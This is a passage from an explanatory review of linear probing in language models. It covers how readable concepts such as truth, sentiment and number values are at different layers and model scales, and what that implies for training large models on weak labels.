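# How easily concepts can be read from language models, by layer and by model scale, and what this says about learning from weak supervision

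## Background: linear probes, salience and training on weak labels

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, to find out what they encode. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe can separate true sentences from false ones outside its training set, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. The *linear accessibility* of a concept is how well a linear probe can detect it in new inputs.

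Studies of language models have reported that linear accessibility often peaks in a model's middle layers, and that it rises with model size and with the amount of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Both trends are relevant to a puzzle in AI safety research, which is why a large model trained on a smaller model's faulty labels often ends up better at the task than the smaller model. One explanation is that the large model already had the concept in an accessible form, so poor labels were enough to bring it out.

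### From a text to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so a vector h leaves the layer as h + r(h). The running sum at a given token is called the residual stream, and a layer's activation vector for that token is the sum after that layer's update. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. In models that generate text, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, because attention cannot use later tokens.

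A text of thirty tokens has thirty activation vectors at every layer, but a probe for a property of the whole text needs one. Many researchers use the last token's vector, since only that one can draw on the full text. Others average over the tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes the averaged probe as (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ, where n is the number of tokens, w is the probe's weights and xⱼ is the vector at token j. Because the probe is linear, averaging the tokens' scores gives the same result as scoring their average vector.

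Probe accuracy depends on whether the probe uses a word's last token or the average over its tokens. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for the spelling of words. For a word's last letter, accuracy was 0.314 above a baseline with the last token and 0.177 above it with the average. The average did better for the first letter and the most frequent letter. A low score may therefore only mean that the researcher used the wrong token.

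### Two probes, and one sentence followed through

The most common probe is logistic regression. It has one weight for each entry of the activation vector x and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training picks the weights w and the offset b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The mass-mean probe needs no such optimisation. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the positive examples and μ⁻ that of the negative ones. The probe's direction is the difference between them:

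θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(x) = σ(θ·x)

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proposed this probe in a study of how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. For example, LLaMA-2-13B processes the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and the researcher records the vector over the full stop after layer 15. The model has 40 layers, so this is a relative depth (a layer's position as a fraction of the number of layers) of 0.375. Marks and Tegmark read there because the full stop was one of the places where changing the activations pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. They tested this on a prompt in which a request for a verdict followed the sentence. They replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how the answer changed.

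Suppose that activation vectors had two entries instead of several thousand, and that the researcher had already subtracted the overall average. If the true city sentences average (2, 1) and the false ones (−2, −1), then θ is (4, 2). If the Chicago sentence has the vector (−1.5, 0.5), its score is 4 × (−1.5) + 2 × 0.5 = −5, and σ(−5) is about 0.007, so the probe classifies the sentence as false.

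A second version of the formula, p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), uses Σ, the covariance of the activations around their own class averages. It helps when another feature, such as the topic of the sentence, has a direction that overlaps with that of truth, because Σ⁻¹ tilts the decision boundary to discount the overlap. Logistic regression makes the same kind of correction in its weights, and Marks and Tegmark prove that the two coincide given unlimited data and an equal spread in both classes. In their view, the mass-mean probe has the advantage of also providing θ, an estimate of the truth direction itself, separately from the tilted boundary. They apply the correction only when the test sentences come from the same dataset as the training sentences.

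### Present, accessible, used

Probing one layer after another goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate classifier softmax(Wh + b) to the activations h of each layer in image classifiers, where softmax extends σ to more than two classes. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent after the last residual layer. Language researchers had started similar work a year earlier. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 studies of word embeddings.

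Deeper layers of the ResNet gave better probes, even though no layer can contain more information about the label than the one before it. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer. Alain and Bengio use a picture of a lion and a printout of the picture file's raw bytes to illustrate how this can happen. The printout holds more information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly. Saying that a layer contains the information is therefore a weak claim, because the raw input nearly always contains it too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, add that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information. A linear probe can only use weighted sums, so its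 score measures how *accessible* the information is.

In a transformer, the inequality holds for all the vectors of a layer together, but the vector at a single token can gain information from earlier tokens through attention. Acharya and colleagues could not read a word's length from the word's own tokens any better than from its set of letters, but after a question about the length, they could read it at the position where the answer was due.

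Belinkov points out that researchers train the model and the probe separately, so high probe accuracy establishes a correlation but doesn't show that the model uses the information in its own predictions. Testing that requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved towards those it gives for true ones, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full distance. With probes trained on the city sentences, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore find directions with very different effects on the model.

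### What to compare a score with

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 percent and asks whether that is high or low. The simplest comparison is with always predicting the majority class. If 80 percent of the test statements are true, calling every statement true scores 80 percent without using any information from the model.

Researchers can check a probing set-up by randomly shuffling the training labels and retraining the probe, leaving the activations and test labels unchanged. The probe's performance should fall to chance, and if it does not, something is wrong with the set-up. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes trained to classify the evidence given to a model into three categories scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on 13 models with real labels. With shuffled labels they averaged 0.332, almost exactly the one third expected by chance.

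Hewitt and Liang devised a harder version, the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On part-of-speech tagging, with activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, and a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 and the network's was 4.5. Linear probes can also have low selectivity. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which covers newer models, selectivity was near zero for a word's identity and between 0.4 and 0.6 for its inflection.

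Control tasks suit properties of words. For a property of a whole sentence, such as truth or sentiment, a more telling comparison is a predictor that sees only the input text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the same kind of classifier as its probe, with word counts in place of activations. The difference this makes to the reading of a score can be large. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the task was to tell ten emotions apart:

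| Predictor | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Word counts only | 54.6 |
| Best probe on activations | 63.6 |

The probe scores about 54 points above chance but only 9 points above a baseline that uses the words alone. Those 9 points are the only evidence about what the model adds to the text.

The accuracy that such surface predictors reach is the *nuisance floor*. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes reporting a probe's position between this floor and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows: (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor). His reanalysis of the LLaMA-2 truth data shows that the floor depends on the test. On sentences that compare two numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there means little. The same classifier, trained on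 these sentences and tested on Spanish–English translations, scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. With the ceiling set to 1, the probes score 0.94 on Garg's measure.

### Training on weak labels

The experiment behind the safety interest in accessibility comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started from the worry that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in they let a small model supervise a large one, in three steps:

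1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, that is, continue its training on the task. This is the *weak supervisor*. Its predictions on fresh examples are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.

They summarise the outcome as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

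PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. The formula has the same form as Garg's. It is sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 60 and a ceiling at 62, one point of noise in the student's score shifts PGR by 0.5.

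Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing that Burns and colleagues tried. On 22 language-processing tasks, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with student size and often exceeded 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as students got larger, and on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, it was usually around 0.1.

Training rewards a student for reproducing its supervisor's labels, errors included, so it is not obvious why the student should do better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already given the large model a good representation of the task, and the weak labels only have to elicit it. If so, much depends on the concept's *salience*, meaning how readily further training can draw on it in the model's representations. They offer linear accessibility as "one possible measure" of salience. If a linear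 probe on the frozen activations comes close to the best solution, then eliciting the concept means finding one direction, a far smaller search than one over all the model's weights. They measured this only in the final layer's activations, where fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read, and they listed a good definition of salience among the open problems. Marks and Tegmark use the word differently, for a feature along which the data vary a great deal.

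For the proposed measure, researchers usually fit the probe to correct labels, while the student trains on labels that mix the concept with the supervisor's mistakes. High accessibility therefore shows that a good direction exists, but not that training on weak labels will find it.

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining. Acharya and colleagues compare finished models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from seven families that differ in more than size. Probing *checkpoints*, copies of a model that its developers saved partway through pretraining, varies the amount of pretraining while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A series of checkpoints is public for the Pythia models, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probes at 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Burns and colleagues rank their students by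 pretraining compute, which grows with both parameters and pretraining, so their ranking doesn't separate the two effects.

The first question is which layer to read a concept from, since probes on image classifiers improved up to the last layer and probes on language models often do not. The second is at what scale, in parameters or in pretraining, a probe gives a faithful estimate, and how much of the upward trend remains when measured against a proper baseline. The third is whether rising accessibility explains why larger students often recover more of the performance gap, or is only correlated with it.

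## The case that concepts are easiest to read in the middle layers

Many researchers expect concepts to be easiest to read somewhere in the middle of a language model and harder to read near the end, although those who need one vector for a text have usually taken it from the final layer. The final layer has to predict the next token, so a concept such as sentiment matters there only if it helps with that prediction. Alain and Bengio found that probes on an image classifier kept improving almost to the end of the network, but that network had learned to predict the same 1,000 labels as the probes.

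An experiment on a vision model fits this reasoning. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed the model's layers before and after fine-tuning it on a new set of images. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers gave the best accuracy when the new images differed a lot from those in pretraining. Once the model had trained on the probe's own task, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers instead of peaking in the middle.

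### Scores at every layer

The broadest evidence for language models comes from Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*. They used the output of each layer in turn as an embedding, a vector that stands for a whole text, and scored it on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public set of tests for such vectors. Their models work in quite different ways:

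- Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that predict the next token and see only the text before it.
- Mamba also predicts the next token, but it has no attention and instead updates a running state as it reads.
- BERT is a transformer that sees the whole text at once and learned by filling in hidden words.
- The LLM2Vec models are Llama 3 models that their developers converted to attend in both directions.

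Skean and colleagues found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, by an average of 2 to 16 percent, and that the best layer was often around the middle. They also plotted the average of the 32 scores against relative depth for three of the architectures, and in all three the intermediate layers scored above the last.

Only ten of the 32 tasks are classification tasks, for which the benchmark fits a linear probe (logistic regression) to the embeddings. The other 22 cover sentence similarity, clustering, ranking candidate texts and spotting duplicates, and they mostly depend on distances between embeddings. A probe can learn to give an irrelevant direction a weight near zero, while a distance counts every direction. If the last layers add a lot of information about the next token, this will therefore hurt distances more than probes, so some of the 16 percent gain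 may not reflect how easily a linear probe can read concepts. Each comparison also sets the best of many layers against a single one, which favours the intermediate layers even if all layers are equally good. This bias could matter for a gain of 2 percent, but it hardly matters for one of 16 percent.

Finding the best layer this way requires labelled data, so Skean and colleagues also looked for signs of a good layer that need no labels. Most of their seven measures build on *matrix-based entropy*. Suppose that the rows of a matrix Z are activation vectors. The eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ measure how much the vectors spread along each of their principal directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to one, and the entropy is

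S(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With two directions that have equal shares, S is 0.69. If one direction has 90 percent, S falls to 0.33. A low value means that the vectors lie mostly along a few directions, which Skean and colleagues call compression. The seven measures are:

- *Prompt entropy* is S for the tokens of a single text.
- *Dataset entropy* is S for the average vectors of many texts.
- *Effective rank* is a related count of the directions in use, and it never exceeds e to the power S.
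- *Curvature* is the average angle by which the path from one token's vector to the next changes direction.
- *InfoNCE*, *LiDAR* and *DiME* are three ways to test whether two copies of a text with different typing errors get similar vectors.

In Pythia-410M, all seven measures were strongly associated with the task scores, and DiME had the strongest association. LiDAR and dataset entropy had the strongest associations in BERT, so the best measure depends on the architecture. Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to correlate over so few points, so this is a weak test of whether the measures can find the best layer.

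Prompt entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia models. Among models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip is deeper in larger ones. It also deepens over pretraining, while the first layers settle early. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers discard noise and keep what matters. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and Mamba also do better with intermediate layers, even though BERT's entropy stays high at all depths and Mamba's is fairly flat.

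The evidence on geometry also conflicts. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also found that activations from intermediate layers best predicted recordings of human brain activity. But those layers had a high intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the activations vary, and next-token prediction reduced it. Prompt entropy describes the tokens of a single text, so this finding and the one about prompt entropy can both be true. Together, though, they make it harder to say that compression makes a layer good.

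Skean and colleagues think that the training goal causes the peak in the middle layers. They probed five vision models, and in four of them accuracy increased all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in the middle. AIM learned to predict the next patch of an image from the patches before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. BERT doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it learned to predict words but not the next token.

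### From words to concepts to the next token

The usual explanation for a peak in the middle is that a language model first works out what the text means and then turns that into a prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, developed a detailed version from experiments on GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, and recorded how the predictions changed. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, but the models coped well with the loss of almost any one layer in the middle. Lad and colleagues propose that the models go through four stages:

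1. **Detokenization.** The first layers join tokens into words and names. Attention here goes mostly to nearby tokens.
2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers combine these into more abstract features, such as sentiment or whether a statement is true. Probe accuracy rises considerably, but the model makes little progress towards its prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, neurons appear that raise the probability of particular next tokens, and the model starts to turn its features into a prediction.
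4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it. The model removes features that it no longer needs and that would add noise to the prediction.

Suppose a probe scores sentences along the truth direction, and the average scores of true and false sentences are 4 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The best threshold classifies about 98 percent of them correctly. If the last layers remove most of this feature and the gap shrinks to 1, the best threshold gets only 69 percent right. Adding new features about the next token does less damage, because a probe can learn to ignore a direction that carries no information about truth. But this takes enough training examples, and it works fully only if the new direction doesn't overlap with the truth direction.

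Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries between them. Their evidence that probes improve in the second stage comes from earlier studies, and they did not test whether probes get worse in the fourth. The claim that the last layers make concepts harder to separate is therefore an inference from those layers' role in prediction.

Their evidence that the second stage makes little progress towards the prediction comes from the *logit lens*. The last step of a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to the vector of an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there:

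p_ℓ = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, W is the scoring matrix and LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step. If the earlier layers write the same information in a different form, the logit lens will miss it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) tested another way of reading the vectors. After the first layer, this method ranked the model's final choice first among about 100,000 tokens in roughly 20 percent of cases, while the logit lens found almost nothing until the final phase. The model may thus start on its prediction much earlier than the four stages imply. The paper still supports the idea of a distinct last phase, in which large updates along a few directions write the final token.

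Feature counts in newer models also place the change around the middle layers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, to Google's Gemma-3-4B. It found about 1,500 features related to the content of the next token at layer 17 and about 3,500 at layer 24, after which the number stayed constant. The model has 34 layers, so the increase runs from half to about 70 percent of the depth. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise reports that features that promote particular tokens appear after about half the depth.

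But the late layers also affect the content of a prediction, not only its wording. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), models settled easy predictions such as function words in early layers and used later ones to recall facts and to reason. A concept that depends on a recalled fact may only become readable once the model has recalled it, so it would be easiest to read closer to the final layer.

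### Number values and sentiment

The value of a number is a clear example of a concept that is easiest to read in the middle layers. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", with random numbers of 2 to 10 digits. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts log₂ of the number from the activation vector at its last digit. This works like a linear probe, but predicts a quantity instead of a class.

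They plotted the predictions for the first number at three layers of LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32:

- At layer 0, numbers of the same length got nearly the same prediction, so the probe was mostly reading how many digits there were.
- At layer 10, the predictions were very close to the real values.
- At layer 30, evenly spread errors had appeared.

In both LLaMA-2 models, the intermediate layers gave the most precise predictions. The correlation between predicted and real values was high at all layers and fell only slightly near the end. By a stricter measure, fewer than half of the predictions at every layer were within 1 percent of the real number. "Near-perfect" at layer 10 therefore describes the general fit, not exact recovery.

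Probes that read a number's value at its digits may get worse in late layers because the model no longer uses the activations at that position. In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues replaced the activations at a number's digits with those from a question with a different number. Replacements before layer 14 changed the answer strongly, and those after layer 20 hardly changed it. At the last token of the question, the pattern was reversed. By the later layers, the model has apparently moved the information it needs to the position where it produces the answer.

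Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models usually had its largest effect on the model's predictions near the middle layers. They derived the direction from simple template reviews ("I thought this movie was incredible") and tested it on phrases from real film reviews. For each pair of a positive and a negative phrase, they swapped only the part of the activation along that direction, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted between "good" and "bad". If the direction had only marked positive and negative words, they would have expected the first or last layer to work best. They speculate that the model forms an abstract notion of sentiment in its middle layers. The test does not measure probe accuracy, but it has the advantage of showing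 what the model uses.

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, did measure probe accuracy, on three instruction-tuned Llama models and three sets of film reviews. The table gives the best layer and its accuracy when the probe reads the last token:

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | layer 8, 93.5% | layer 8, 90.1% | layer 8, 87.9% |
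| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | layer 13, 95.2% | layer 13, 91.8% | layer 13, 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | layer 14, 95.3% | layer 11, 92.7% | layer 14, 91.8% |

In all nine cases, the best layer is between about a third and halfway through the model. Di Palma and colleagues tried twelve kinds of classifier and reported the best for each case, which was linear in six. They also compared layers on the test set, so the accuracies are probably a little too high.

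The peak is less sharp when the probe uses more than the last token. With a vector that combines the average, maximum and minimum over all tokens, the best layer for SST-2 moved to layer 5 in the 3B model and layer 3 in the 8B model. Layers 12 and 14 scored within 0.2 points of these, so accuracy barely changed over a wide range of depths. One likely reason is that attention takes several layers to bring the sentiment of earlier words to the last token, while a vector that covers all the tokens includes those words directly. The position of the peak may therefore depend partly on which token the researcher reads. For a finer sorting into six emotions, the best layers were among the first.

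In other cases accuracy levels off without declining. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), probes on the last token of Llama 3.2 1B reached their best accuracy for emotions by layer 10 of 16 and did not improve significantly afterwards. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), probes and interventions for political perspective also work best in the middle layers, and Agarwal and colleagues found layer 15 of a 28-layer model best for six concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness.

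### Better answers before the last layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models prompts with up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as sorting reviews by sentiment. In some prompts, all the examples were mislabeled according to a fixed rule, so that, for example, every positive review was labeled "negative". Models tend to copy such patterns. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to see what each model would have answered at every layer.

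Accuracy was about the same for correct and misleading prompts in the early layers. After a certain point, which they call the critical layer, it continued to rise with correct examples and fell with misleading ones. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 in all but two of the datasets. They then removed the late layers entirely and ran the models again. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 14 datasets:

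| Model | Misleading examples, full model | Misleading, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's 10-point gain is clearly more than noise. Llama2-7B is further evidence, since its answers after layer 19 were better than its final answers on all 14 datasets.

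Most of the damage came from attention in the late layers. Removing only the late attention heads (the separate units of an attention step) from GPT-J raised accuracy with misleading examples to 47.6 percent, while removing only the late feed-forward networks left it at 38.0 percent. Some of these heads attend to earlier examples and copy their labels. Removing five of them closed an average of 39 percent of the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts, with almost no loss of accuracy on correct prompts.

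This supports the view that a model's output can be worse than what its middle layers contain. It is weaker evidence that concepts become hard to read in the late layers. Halawi and colleagues did not train probes, and the logit lens only shows which token the model favours. A probe on the last layer might still find the correct label when the model outputs the wrong one. The late heads cause the error by copying false labels from the prompt, and the experiment does not show that the model erases the true label.

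### Newer models and the cost of the final layer

Odonnat and colleagues trained linear probes on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They fitted logistic regressions to activations averaged over each text's tokens, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The probes worked best around 70 percent of the way through the layers for Qwen3 and near 50 percent for the other two families.

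They also looked inside the layers. Before its feed-forward network, each layer makes a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and this copy turned out to be the best place to probe in eight of the nine models. The table gives the average accuracy at the final layer, in percent, and the change in points from moving to 60 percent depth:

| Model | Final layer, residual stream | Residual stream at 60% depth | Rescaled copy at 60% depth |
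|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 |

The middle layers are still ahead on these models, but by much less than 16 percent. In the residual stream, which most probing studies read, moving to 60 percent depth gains at most 1.3 points, and in one model it loses a point. The tasks and models differ from those of Skean and colleagues, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. The small gains fit the earlier point about distances, since a trained probe can learn to ignore much of what the last layers add. It is unclear why the rescaled copy is better, but a few tokens with very large vectors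 may dominate the average over a text, and rescaling each vector first would even this out.

If concepts are easiest to read in the middle layers, the final layer alone gives too low an estimate of their salience. The underestimate should be largest for concepts that the model needs to understand the text but not to choose the next word, because it can drop those by the final layer. It also seems to grow with model size. In all three families, the advantage of the rescaled copy over the final layer grew with the number of parameters, from 2.1 to 3.5 points in Qwen3. Comparing small and large models at the final layer alone would then underestimate how much accessibility grows with scale.

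This also affects how to interpret the weak-label experiments, since Burns and colleagues probed only the final layer. If the concept was already easy to read halfway through the model, fine-tuning on weak labels may mostly have trained the later layers to carry it to the output. The student would then have needed much less from its supervisor than a probe on the original model's last layer would suggest.

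## The case that no single depth is best

Skean and colleagues found that some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, though not necessarily the same layer each time. Researchers who doubt that the middle layers are special argue that the best depth depends on the concept, the model and the token the probe reads, and that for many concepts there is no peak. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) probed 25 models on 13 datasets and concluded that "no fixed depth rule transfers".

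When a probe's accuracy is nearly the same across layers, the layer with the highest accuracy is a poor summary of the results. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) therefore also reports two other numbers. The onset layer is the first layer where a probe reaches an accuracy of 0.6, and the breadth is the share of layers where it does. Suppose that probes for two concepts both peak at 0.9 at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, but the first reaches 0.6 at every layer and the second only at layer 16. Their breadths are 1 and 0.03, and the choice of layer matters much only for the second concept.

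### Flat, falling and rising curves

Probes can identify the language of a text at almost every layer. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes at all 268 layers of six multilingual models to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was at chance (20 percent) on the token embeddings and 99.8 percent after both the first and last transformer layers. Averaged over the five languages, accuracy was above 90 percent after the first layer in all six models. Low accuracy was mostly limited to Chinese sentences, on which probes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.6 percent across layers and scored 59.2 percent at the last.

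The jump at the first layer probably occurs because Kim and Lee read the last token, whose embedding depends only on the token itself. If most sentences end in the same token, that embedding carries no information about the language, but one layer of attention is enough to bring some in from the other words.

Probe accuracy changes with depth very differently for two properties of single words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* tested 25 models in up to six languages for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and for its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. Linear probes for inflection scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, and a little lower in Turkish. Lemmas were easiest to read in layers 0 to 2 and got harder to read in later layers. Lemma accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large, and from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish.

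A token's embedding fully identifies the word, and later layers mix in context and information about the next token. Inflection may remain readable in later layers because the grammar of the following words depends on it. But the lemma probes have low selectivity, so their early peak is partly due to memorisation. A probe can memorise words most easily in early layers, where a word has nearly the same vector in every sentence.

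Some information becomes readable in later layers. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write in its answer. They probed each layer of Qwen3-4B separately on school mathematics problems. The error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third. A probe that read all the layers at once did better than a probe on any single layer, so the layers may hold partly different information about the remaining length.

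They also added the probe's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 8, 16 or 24 of 32. The length of the answers changed smoothly with the strength of this addition only at layer 24, where it went from 0.65 to 1.21 times the usual length over the range that kept the text fluent. An earlier study with nonlinear classifiers had found layers 8 to 15 most informative, and Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the set-up.

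In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) used probes to distinguish sentiment prompts, additions and factual questions, based on the activation averaged over the tokens. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy climbed sharply after the midpoint and kept rising to the end, approaching 90 percent in the final layers. In distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, it peaked around layers 5 and 6. Raja and Vats call these the middle layers, but distilgpt2 has only six, so the peak is at or next to the end. The evidence is weak because the prompts were synthetic and accuracy at GPT-2 medium's final layer was only 73 percent in a separate test.

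The same concept can also have different curves in different models. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) gave models the start of a factual statement, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and probed the last token to predict whether the model was about to recall the fact. They counted a fact as known if most of the correct tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if most ranked in the bottom 30 percent of the vocabulary.

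In Google's Gemma 2 2B, probe accuracy reached about 0.82 by layer 5 of 26, a relative depth of 0.19, and stayed there until a slight dip in the last three layers. In Pythia 12B, it rose slowly across the layers and ended lower than in Gemma. The two are hard to compare directly because each model's own predictions determine the labels. Always guessing the larger class scored about 0.50 for Gemma and 0.69 for Pythia, so the probes beat that baseline by 0.31 in Gemma and 0.12 in Pythia.

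For Pythia 1.4B, the middle layers gave the best probes on the training data, but the upper layers did better on the test data. Comparing layers on the training data would therefore have shown a middle peak that did not hold for new examples. In other cases, accuracy is flat or rises late. Deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models perform about equally well across layers, and information about a word's characters becomes easier to read in the late layers.

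### Harder concepts at greater depth

A more systematic account ties depth to difficulty. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained a logistic regression at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used nine tasks with two possible answers and found that models represent simple concepts in shallow layers, while complex ones need deeper layers. The table gives the accuracy in percent at six depths of Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers:

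| Task | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (is the city in this country?) | 59.0 | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| STSA (sentiment of film reviews) | 66.8 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 73.0 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Sarcasm (in news headlines) | 72.3 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| HateEval (hate speech in tweets) | 73.7 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 81.2 | 82.0 |
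| CommonClaim (is this common knowledge true?) | 73.7 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 75.9 |
| Counterfact (is this lesser-known fact true?) | 49.6 | 69.6 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 77.6 | 72.9 |
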